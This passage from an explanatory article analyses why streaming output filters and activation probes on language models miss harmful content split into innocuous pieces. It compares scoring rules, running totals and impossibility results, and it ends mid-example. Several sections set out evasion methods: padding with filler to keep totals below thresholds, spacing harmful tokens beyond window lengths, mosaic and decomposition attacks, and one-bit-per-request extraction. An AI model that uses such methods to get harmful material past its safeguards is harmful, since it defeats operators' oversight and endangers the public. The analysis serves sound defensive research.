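# Why output safety filters miss harmful content that is split into innocuous pieces

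## What does an output filter do, and what does its threshold decide?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and Gemini, often add a second system to catch harmful text that the model's own training fails to prevent. One such system is an output filter, a separate classifier or a small detector attached to the model's internals that scores what the model writes and can block it. The filter scores one span at a time, where a span is any contiguous stretch of text from a single token (a word or part of a word) to a whole message. It interrupts the response when a score exceeds a fixed threshold. A known weakness is that a person can get the model to deliver harmful material in pieces that each look innocuous, so the filter can score every piece correctly and still fail to detect that the whole is harmful.

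### From prompt to interruption

Some guarded systems score a user's prompt before sending it to the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a design for a streaming safety classifier in which the model and the filter receive the prompt at the same time. The filter labels the prompt, and the surrounding software uses that label to decide whether the conversation continues.

The prompt then reaches the model, which has been trained to decline harmful requests. Attackers get around this training with prompting strategies called jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested one of the company's Claude models on a set of jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons questions. The model blocked 14% of the attempts with refusal training alone and over 95% when filters were added to its input and output.

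If the model starts to answer, it writes one token at a time, and a streaming filter scores the response while the model is still writing and the user is already reading. Each score is a number between 0 and 1 that roughly estimates the probability that the text is harmful. The system stops the response only if a score reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.93 stop the response at the third span. A response that scores 0.85 on every span reaches the user in full, just as it would if every score were 0.01.

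Designers also choose how often the filter scores a response, and *SentGuard* (2026) describes the range of options. Scoring at every token gives the shortest delay, but it requires a filter call for each token and often means judging an incomplete sentence. Scoring only the finished response gives the filter all of the text, but too late to intervene while the model is writing. *SentGuard* scores at the end of each sentence.

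Products differ in what they give the user when a filter fires. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a response in its current service can stop before any output or partway through, usually with a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". Developers should discard any partial text and can have another Claude model take over the request.

### External classifiers, probes, and which side they guard

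An external classifier is a second language model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that processes the text from scratch. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Because the model computes these anyway, the only extra computation is running the probe itself (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with roughly 8 billion for an external classifier with 4 billion parameters.

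The same researchers tested both kinds on about 7,000 exchanges from people who were trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. The probe performed nearly as well as an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more benign scientific requests. The errors of the probe and the external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, and combining the probe's score with the external classifier's worked better than using either alone. The production system the researchers describe therefore uses both. A probe monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an external classifier, and the system then bases its final decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. SC Media reported a similar two-stage design for the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026.

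Either kind can be used as an input filter, which scores the prompt, or an output filter, which scores the response. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only as input filters, so their error rates are at best indirect evidence about output filters. On a sample of their attackers' prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with an output filter as well.

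### The two-classifier design of January 2025

Sharma and colleagues' system is the standard example of separate input and output classifiers. Its training started from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into harmful (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and harmless (such as explaining high-school chemistry). A language model without refusal training wrote prompts across these categories, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed accidental refusals, expanded the remaining data by translating it, paraphrasing it and wrapping it in known jailbreak techniques, added ordinary benign text, and fine-tuned the two classifiers on the result.

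Including data generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%. The researchers think this is probably because the data helped the classifiers distinguish attacks from the harmless queries used to set the thresholds.

The input classifier read the prompt, and the output classifier read only the response. At each token, the output classifier used the text so far to estimate how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and the stream stopped once that estimate crossed the threshold. A response in coded language could get past a classifier that never read the prompt, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a code. In later tests, people still found ways to exploit this gap, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt and conversation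 that produced it.

The two best-known results of the 2025 work come from different versions of the system. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one strategy that gets past the safeguards on most target questions in a domain. That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers used automated attacks to test a later version with rules about chemical weapons. The often-quoted 0.38% refusal rate comes from this later version. It is the increase over the unguarded model in percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

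This matters for comparisons with the 2026 system, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares that figure with the 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues' table gives 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the two-classifier design, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

### Why thresholds sit high

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so an operator who lowers it to catch more attacks risks interrupting more students and chemists doing harmless work. The number of harmless users interrupted for each additional attack caught depends on how rare attacks are.

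Suppose a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% and a recall of 90% checks 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The false positive rate is realistic because Anthropic's 2026 system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. The other numbers are invented.

| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 5,000 |
| Let through | 10 | about 9,994,900 |

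Fewer than two in a hundred of the filter's flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 0.5%, the filter would catch nine more harmful exchanges and interrupt 45,000 more harmless ones.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show where false alarms are concentrated. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Harmless expert text looks more like the harmful text the filter is meant to catch, so a threshold low enough to flag faint signs of harm would also flag a lot of legitimate science.

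Developers therefore tend to set a limit on false alarms first and accept whatever recall that limit allows. Sharma and colleagues capped the added false positives at 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, set looser caps on two other sets of queries, and picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A developer who worries more about misses can accept more false alarms, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic explains that decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

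### Where the pieces can lie

Any workable threshold lets through spans that carry no evidence of harm, and a high one also lets through spans that carry some. A filter's options for catching either kind depend on where the pieces are.

The pieces may all be in different paragraphs of one response. The filter then has the whole text, so a miss results from how it scores the spans and combines the scores. An attacker can also split the request. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters harmful information across benign-looking segments of one context and has the model reassemble it.

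The pieces may instead arrive over several turns of a conversation. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some testers gradually escalated towards a harmful query. Others used decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into requests that each look innocuous alone. Kramár and colleagues built synthetic conversations that open with benign or ambiguous security questions and turn malicious over several turns. The probe they selected for further study missed about 9% of short attack prompts and 26% of these multi-turn attacks. The two sets differ in more than the number of turns, so the gap can't be attributed to splitting alone. A filter that scores each message by itself is at a greater disadvantage because it has no access to the earlier turns.

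An attacker can also open a new session or account for each request. No single conversation then reveals the goal, however well the filter scores it, so the defender needs to keep records after each session ends. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days in almost all cases, and one stated purpose is to catch abuse that spans multiple requests.

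### Two meanings of "a longer window"

A longer window, the obvious remedy for splitting, can mean a longer scoring context or a longer aggregation window. The scoring context is all the text the filter can read when it scores a span. The aggregation window is the run of token scores that the filter averages or otherwise combines before it compares the result with the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe shows how far apart these can be. Its scoring context is the whole exchange up to the current token, because the model's activations at each token depend on everything that came before. Its aggregation window in training was 16 tokens. If $z_t$ is the raw score at token $t$, the smoothed score is

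$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16.$$

Averaging keeps a single stray high score from blocking a harmless response. When the filter is in use, the researchers replace this average with a running average that gives older scores progressively less weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

| Filter | Scoring context | Aggregation window |
|---|---|---|
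| Output classifier of Sharma and colleagues | The response so far | None: each token's score meets the threshold alone |
| Probe of Cunningham and colleagues | The prompt and the response so far | 16 tokens in training, a fading average in use |
| Selected probe of Kramár and colleagues | The prompt, up to about a million tokens | 10 tokens |

A filter can score a tiny span of text using a large context. Some variants of the filter in *PGuard* (2026) update a memory at every token, so each score reflects all the text processed so far.

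Lengthening one window doesn't change the other, and the two changes can have opposite effects. For example, if 16 consecutive tokens in a response score 0.95, all the others score 0.1, and the threshold is 0.9, a 16-token aggregation window reaches an average of 0.95 and the filter blocks the response. A 160-token aggregation window gives the filter no more text to read, and it averages the high scores with so many low ones that the result never exceeds 0.185, so the response passes.

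A longer scoring context can change the token scores themselves. A passage that scores 0.1 when the filter reads only the response might score 0.95 when the filter also reads a prompt that gives the words a second meaning. Two pieces 500 tokens apart never share a 16-token aggregation window, but they can share a scoring context. The later piece's score can then depend on the earlier piece, if the filter has learned in training to connect them.

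## Why can harmful content pass when no single span crosses the threshold?

Harmful content can get past a per-span threshold in two ways. In dilution, each span carries some evidence of harm, but too little to cross the threshold. In compositional harm, no span carries any evidence on its own, because the harm exists only in the combination. A filter can often recover diluted evidence by adding up its scores for the spans, but this can't reveal compositional harm.

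### Evidence that adds up

Statisticians measure evidence with the log-likelihood ratio. For a span $x$ it is

$$z(x) = \ln\frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful text})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless text})}.$$

A span's evidence, its log-likelihood ratio, is 0 if the span is equally common in harmful and harmless text. It is 2 if the span is about 7.4 times as common in harmful text, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and negative if the span is more common in harmless text. If the spans are independent within each kind of text, so that one span gives no information about the next, their probabilities multiply and their log-likelihood ratios add.

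Real filters produce scores between 0 and 1, which are a rough version of the same quantity. If the odds start even, evidence of 2, 4 and 12 corresponds to probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.999994.

Suppose a text has total evidence of 12 and the filter stops any span that reaches 4. The filter stops the text if it is all one span, but if the writer spreads the same content over six spans of 2, every span stays below the threshold and the user receives all of it.

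The filter is right to pass each span on its own. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a span with evidence 2 raises the probability of harm to only about 1 in 13,500, and no operator would interrupt a user for that. The six spans together raise it to about 62%. The filter misses this because it compares each span's evidence with the threshold separately and never adds the evidence up.

### What a running total recovers

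In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald described the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence as it arrives. The test keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and compares it with two limits. At the upper limit it declares the text harmful, at the lower limit it declares the text harmless, and in between it waits for the next span. If the designer accepts a false positive rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, the limits are approximately

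$$\text{upper} = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

A false positive rate of 1.65% and a miss rate of 10% give limits of about 4 and −2.3. The diluted text reaches a total of 4 at its second span, so the filter stops it there. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test assumes that a text is harmful throughout or harmless throughout. Three harmless opening spans of −1 would take the total to −3, and the test would clear the text before the first harmful span appeared. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which he proposed for quality control in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

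$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

A harmless opening now can't offset the harmful spans that follow it. However long the opening is, the total is 0 when the harmful part begins, so two spans that score 2 each still bring it to 4.

Each reset also gives harmless text another chance to trigger a false alarm, so a long enough text will eventually trigger one. With true log-likelihood ratios and a threshold of $h$, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $e^h$ spans. This lower bound is only about 55 spans at a threshold of 4, but about 22,000 at a threshold of 10. If each harmful span scores 2, raising the threshold from 4 to 10 delays detection from the second span to the fifth. A higher threshold can therefore greatly reduce false alarms with only a small delay, as long as the harmful spans continue.

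*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to the turns of a conversation. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. When the total is high but still below the alarm level, a small model simulates how the conversation might continue and can raise the alarm early.

On the main benchmark, the system flagged attacks an average of 1.11 turns before the guarded model complied. Five filters that judged each turn alone flagged them an average of 0.07 to 0.59 turns after it complied. The system also flagged fewer harmless conversations, 7.9% compared with 15% to 22% for those filters.

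CUSUM accounts for only part of the result. The risk scores come from a detector that reads the model's internal state after it has processed the whole conversation so far. Yan and colleagues attribute most of the early warning to the simulated continuations and say that CUSUM mainly suppresses false alarms. A false positive rate of 7.9% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, although the researchers made the test harder by matching the harmless conversations to the attacks by topic.

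Subtracting the harmless average would also cause false alarms much sooner in very long harmless conversations. The adjusted scores average about zero on harmless text, so chance variation would eventually push the total to the alarm level. True log-likelihood ratios average below zero on such text, which keeps pulling the total down.

Adding span scores together assumes that the spans are independent, which they rarely are in real text. Six spans of a harmless chemistry answer might each score 2 because they share a technical vocabulary. The last five add little evidence once the first has established the topic, but a filter that simply adds the scores reaches 12. The correct method is to score each span given everything before it, which requires a longer scoring context as well as a running total.

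### How harmless text cancels the total

A writer can also lower the total by adding filler. If two harmless spans scoring −1 each follow every span scoring +2, the CUSUM total runs 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never exceeds 2. The table compares the possible arrangements at a threshold of 4.

| Arrangement of the same harmful content | Filter that scores each span alone | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| One span of 12 | Stops it | Stops it |
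| Six spans of +2 | Misses it | Stops it at the 2nd span |
| Six spans of +2, each followed by one span of −1 | Misses it | Stops it at the 5th span |
| Six spans of +2, each followed by two spans of −1 | Misses it | Misses it |

CUSUM fails in the last row because it counts every harmless span as evidence against harm. That would be reasonable if harmful passages contained no harmless spans, but a user who wants the harmful content can skip the filler. The evidence over all 18 spans adds up to 0, so a plain sum over the finished text would miss the harmful content too.

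Because real scores vary, a padded text will sometimes trigger the alarm by chance, but the designer can't rely on this. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on memory reuse in AI agents, notes that analyses of CUSUM with a wrong model of the data usually assume that the total still tends to rise after the change. That assumption fails when the text contains enough filler.

A threshold of 2 would catch the padded text at its first span, but it would also flag far more harmless text. Suppose 1% of the spans in harmless responses score +2 and nearly all the others score −1. With a threshold of 4, CUSUM flags about 0.17% of harmless 18-span responses, because reaching 4 takes two or more +2 spans close together. With a threshold of 2, one +2 span is enough, and CUSUM flags about 17%. The writer can still evade the lower threshold by cutting the content into twelve +1 spans and putting one harmless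 span after each, so that the total never exceeds 1.

The designer could instead score filler as 0, reasoning that harmful texts may contain it too. Then nothing would bring the total down after a stray span of +2. At the same 1% rate, harmless text would reach a total of 4 after 200 spans on average, and the filter would block nearly every very long conversation.

### Harm that exists only in the combination

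In a simple example of compositional harm, a message's meaning depends on two bits in different spans. The message is harmful if the bits differ (01 or 10) and harmless if they match (00 or 11), a rule called exclusive-or. In each case, the two possible pairs are equally likely.

| First bit | Second bit | Probability if harmful | Probability if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
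| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first bit is 1 in half of harmful messages and half of harmless ones, so its evidence score is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The same is true of the second bit. An average, a weighted sum or a CUSUM of these scores is therefore 0 for every message. A lower threshold doesn't help, because a threshold of 0 would flag every span that carries no information. A filter that reads both bits and applies the rule can classify every message correctly.

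In ordinary language, when one passage refers to another, its meaning depends on that other passage. For example, the reply "the second one" is harmless or harmful depending on a list that may be several messages back.

One equation covers both cases. For any two spans, the evidence of the pair is

$$\ln\frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x_1, x_2 \mid \text{harmless})} = z(x_1) + z(x_2) + d(x_1, x_2),$$

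where $d$ measures how much more strongly the two spans go together in harmful text than in harmless text. In pure dilution $d$ is 0 and the separate scores contain all the evidence. In the exclusive-or example the separate scores are 0 and $d$ contains all of it. Most real attempts to split harmful content probably fall between these extremes, with pieces that look slightly suspicious alone and much more so together. A running total can recover only the first two terms.

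### The 2023 impossibility argument

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably block harmful meaning. They define a filter, or censorship mechanism, as a function that returns permitted strings unchanged and replaces any other string with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Semantic censorship permits strings based on their meaning, while syntactic censorship permits them based on their form, for example by checking for banned words.

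Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So no filter can correctly sort every program a model might write into permitted and forbidden. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length.

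A second proof covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer at the user's request, and that the user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter has no information about. It also assumes that a transformed version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can reverse it. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit everything or nothing.

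Suppose, for contradiction, that the filter permits some strings and forbids others. For any permitted string, there is a reversible transformation that turns a forbidden string into it, so the permitted string could be an encoded forbidden text. By the third assumption, the filter must then forbid that string, which contradicts the supposition that it was permitted.

This rules out a guarantee, but a filter that estimates probabilities doesn't offer one. A cake recipe could in principle be an encoded version of something dangerous, but the filter can assign that a very low probability. The attacker also has to choose the transformation before knowing what the model will write. Glukhov and colleagues point out that an attacker usually doesn't know which outputs the filter permits and would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text tends to look scrambled, so an operator could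 block unreadable output, though this would also affect people with harmless reasons for producing it.

The second result also covers only filters that judge the output by itself. The researchers say it doesn't apply to filters that combine the input with the output, and they leave out methods that read a model's internal activations, so it covers neither exchange classifiers nor probes.

An appendix describes an extreme form of the exclusive-or example, the one-time pad, which combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit. Without the secret bits, every message of the same length is equally plausible, so a filter gains nothing by reading more of the output. The model also needs the secret bits, which the researchers suggest an attacker could plant in the training data.

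Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a related result for filters that read both the prompt and the response. They show that for every language model there is another, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The proof constructs both the second model and the measure of harm, so the result rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it does not show how often a user could defeat a filter on an ordinary one.

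### Mosaic prompts

The part of the 2023 paper closest to splitting concerns what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. They write a forbidden text $w$ as

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n\}),$$

where the $e_i$ are permitted pieces and $S$ is the structure that combines them. A user who knows $S$ requests each piece in a separate context and assembles the result. Their example is a malicious program made of functions that also have ordinary uses. A filter can check that each piece is permitted, but it has no access to the other pieces or to $S$.

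The researchers give an extreme example of this, in which a filter permits only two output strings. The user treats one string as 0 and the other as 1, then has the model reveal a forbidden answer one bit at a time in separate contexts. Only a filter that always returns the same string would prevent this. The researchers present the example as a worst-case construction, not a theorem. It requires a model that can convert the answer accurately and an input filter that allows the requests. An exchange classifier would have a better chance of catching the attack, because each request is informative even though the output it produces isn't.

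The researchers also concede that mosaic prompts may require the user to know a lot, including how the pieces fit together and which permitted requests will produce them. A model that supplies letters of the alphabet adds nothing to what the user knows, because anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. Whether a piece is dangerous therefore depends on how much it adds to the attacker's knowledge, which classifying outputs as permitted or forbidden doesn't measure.

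### Measuring leaked information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that does. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary succeeds by getting the model to produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary succeeds by becoming more confident in a forbidden answer, even if every output along the way is acceptable. If $p_0$ is the attacker's belief in the correct answer before the exchange and $p_1$ the belief afterwards, they define the leakage as

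$$\text{leakage} = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The factor $p_1$ makes the measure depend on the attacker's final belief. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply the belief by nine, but the leakage is about 1.98 for the first and only about 0.02 for the second.

They then consider a defence that limits the expected leakage of every single answer to $\varepsilon$, whatever the question and whatever the attacker believed beforehand. The defence keeps no record of earlier answers, because an attacker can ask each question in a new context. For $k$ answers they prove that

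$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how far answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers once the secret is fixed.

The first term corresponds to dilution, since $k$ answers that each stay within the limit can together leak $k$ times that limit. The second corresponds to compositional harm. In the exclusive-or example, each bit alone leaks nothing, so $\varepsilon$ can be 0 and all of the leakage comes from the second term. Glukhov and colleagues note that this term disappears if the model's answers are fixed functions of a single true answer, or are independent given that answer.

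A defence can meet the limit by randomly withholding answers. It returns the real answer with probability $t$ and an empty string otherwise, where $t$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the most that any answer could leak. For example, an operator who wants to cap the additive part of the total leakage from ten answers at 1 must set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. If the worst answer could leak 2, then $t$ is 0.05, and a harmless user gets a real answer one time in twenty wherever the defence applies.

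The researchers also prove a more general limit for any defence of this kind. An answer can be very useful to a harmless user only if the knowledge that user wants is largely separate from the forbidden knowledge or the answer makes an attacker more confident in something permitted. The limits depend on the range of beliefs attackers might start with, which no operator knows in practice. Their main value is showing why stricter protection against splitting makes a model less useful.

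The same paper tests an automated decomposition attack. A small model writes the subquestions, puts them to a larger model and combines the answers. The larger model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 checked its inputs and outputs. The original questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. They allowed six subquestions per attack and compared the results with PAIR, a jailbreak in which a model repeatedly rewrites its prompt to get an answer.

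| Attack | Small model | Leakage, biology / chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 / 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 / 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 / 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons and triggered fewer flags. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in every comparison except chemistry with Mistral. If an attacker's belief in the right answer rose from 25% to about 81%, the leakage would be 0.95.

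### Can an incomplete filter still raise the cost?

Despite the impossibility results, a filter that forces attackers to split a task and reassemble the answers will still stop some of them if doing so takes skill. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in *Position* (2024), a revised version of the 2023 paper, that their results concern worst cases. They leave it to future work to develop filters that hold against attackers with limited abilities.

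The effort needed to evade a filter varies greatly with the method. The attacker who extracts a forbidden answer one bit per request needs 8,000 requests for 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character. Evading a running total takes much less effort. In the dilution example, six spans of +2 get past a filter that scores each span alone. To stay below a CUSUM threshold of 4, the writer must add at least nine spans of filler, for a total of 15. The model can write the filler itself, so the attacker needs little more than a longer response.

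The skill argument is more convincing for compositional harm because expertise is harder to obtain than filler. But the experiment in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* weakens it, because models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did both the splitting and the reassembly. A person who can run such a model doesn't need to know how to divide a question. The 2023 paper also suggests that a user might learn the structure of a task from the guarded model.

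But the experiment used multiple-choice questions about single facts. Answering these is easier than producing a working procedure with many steps, where one wrong or missing piece can ruin the result and a novice may not notice. The results on the 99 questions therefore show that software can replace some of the attacker's skill, but not that it can replace the expertise needed for a whole project.

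Each extra request also raises the risk of detection. With Llama 3.1 8B writing the subquestions, the filter raised about one flag for every 33 biology attacks and one for every nine chemistry attacks. If the operator closes an account after its first flag, an attacker who needs hundreds of facts would lose several accounts, while an attacker who needs only one fact would probably never be noticed.

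## How do filters combine scores along a response, and what does each rule miss?

The probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe score each token, and a rule combines these scores into one number that the filter compares with its threshold. Most of these rules take an average or a maximum. An average can hide a few high scores among many low ones, and a maximum can block a harmless response because of one odd word. The rule therefore affects how thinly a writer must spread harmful content to get it past the filter.

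### Seven combining rules

Raw scores are log-odds, so they can be negative, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Let $z_t$ be the raw score at token $t$ and $T$ the number of tokens. The simplest rule is the mean,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t.$$

A filter that averages token scores uses the whole response and hardly reacts to one stray token. But harmless tokens lower the average, so the filter can miss a short harmful passage in a long response.

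Filler can't lower the maximum score, $\max_t z_t$. But with this rule, a single wrong score is enough to cause a false alarm, and a longer text has more chances to produce a wrong score.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced a compromise for probes, the maximum of rolling means. The filter averages each run of $M$ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

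$$\max_t \bar{z}_t,$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is again the average of the $M$ scores ending at token $t$.

When a filter averages scores over nearby tokens, a single stray high score triggers it only if it outweighs the low scores around it, and text far from a harmful passage can't dilute that passage's score. The filter misses harmful tokens that have enough filler between them, because the filler lowers the average.

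An exponential moving average, which Anthropic's probe uses in deployment, does much the same job:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly older scores lose weight. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, while at $\alpha = 0.1$ the latest 16 carry 81%. The filter stops the response as soon as the average $e_t$ crosses the threshold, which is equivalent to comparing the highest value of the average with the threshold.

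Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens matter. It computes a second number for each token, $m_t$, and uses it to weight the scores:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t z_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{m_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{m_s}}.$$

Softmax weighting is a simpler version in which the scores themselves set the weights, so that $m_t = z_t$. Both versions can pick out a few important tokens in a text of ordinary length. But the weights must add up to 1, and in a very long text the tiny weights of the harmless tokens can together exceed those of the harmful ones.

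Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to avoid this. The probe has several heads, each with its own way of scoring tokens, and the rule adds up the highest score from each head:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t z_t^{(h)}.$$

The heads' highest scores can come from different places in the response, so two heads could in principle respond to two distant pieces of the same content. Each head can also produce the same false alarms as an ordinary maximum.

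The last rule comes from He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. It averages the $K$ highest rolling means instead of taking only the top one:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar{z}_t,$$

where $\mathcal{T}_K$ contains the end positions of those $K$ windows. The aim is to make the filter respond to sustained evidence and ignore isolated keywords.

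The best rule depends on where the evidence lies. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, and tested them on six outside datasets. Attention, softmax and mean did best, which they think is because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means nearly matched them only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to judge the stakes.

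The attention probe used the whole conversation, but keywords could still mislead it. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Placing a high-stakes request inside a low-stakes one could also lower the score. In one example, a request for help with harassment followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

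### The same tokens in two arrangements

Suppose two 160-token responses each have 16 tokens that score +6 and 144 that score −2, and the threshold is 0. The high-scoring tokens are consecutive in the first response and occur at every tenth position in the second. A third response is harmless, but the probe wrongly scores one word +6.

The table shows the score under each rule, and any positive score stops the response. Windows are 16 tokens long, and the moving averages start at −2.

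| Rule | 16 high tokens together | One high token in every ten | One stray high token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.95 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 4.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Softmax weighting | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Mean of the top 8 windows | 5 | −1 | −1.5 |

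The mean misses the harmful content in both arrangements. The rolling mean, the slower moving average and the top-8 rule catch it only when the high-scoring tokens are together. When those tokens are ten apart, a 16-token window contains at most two of them, so its average is at most $(2 \times 6 - 14 \times 2)/16 = -1$. A window needs at least five high-scoring tokens to average above 0.

The maximum, the faster moving average and softmax weighting catch both arrangements, but at this threshold every rule that catches the spread-out content also stops the harmless response.

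Changing the threshold helps only until the writer adds enough filler. With a threshold of −1.5, a filter that uses the mean would catch both harmful arrangements and pass the harmless response. But if filler brought the response to 1,600 tokens, the same 16 high tokens would give a mean of −1.92, and the filter would miss them again.

The example holds token scores constant to isolate the effect of the combining rule. Real token scores depend on the earlier text, so moving the pieces apart changes the scores as well as their positions. An attacker also can't normally see the scores and has to guess which words to separate.

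### Why a harmless opening should score as harmless

Cunningham and colleagues smoothed their probe's scores because they assumed that harmful content produces consistent evidence over consecutive tokens. This is reasonable for ordinary harmful text, but it no longer holds when a writer spreads the content out.

The researchers tested several window lengths on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Performance improved as the window grew from one token to about 16, then got worse when it grew much longer. The best length for that set may not be the best for attacks designed around a 16-token window.

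A combining rule depends on the scores it combines, and training a streaming probe to produce useful scores is difficult. The training data has one label for each whole exchange, but the probe must score every token before the exchange is complete. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question about chemistry, but only one later turns harmful. The identical openings then have opposite labels. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the opening a 0.5 probability of harm. But the opening is harmless, so someone who writes only that part should get a low score.

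Cunningham and colleagues address this with a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}},$$

where $\sigma$ converts a raw score to a probability and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest windows dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

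Suppose an exchange has 100 windows that score −4, followed by 10 that score +4. The penalty depends on its label:

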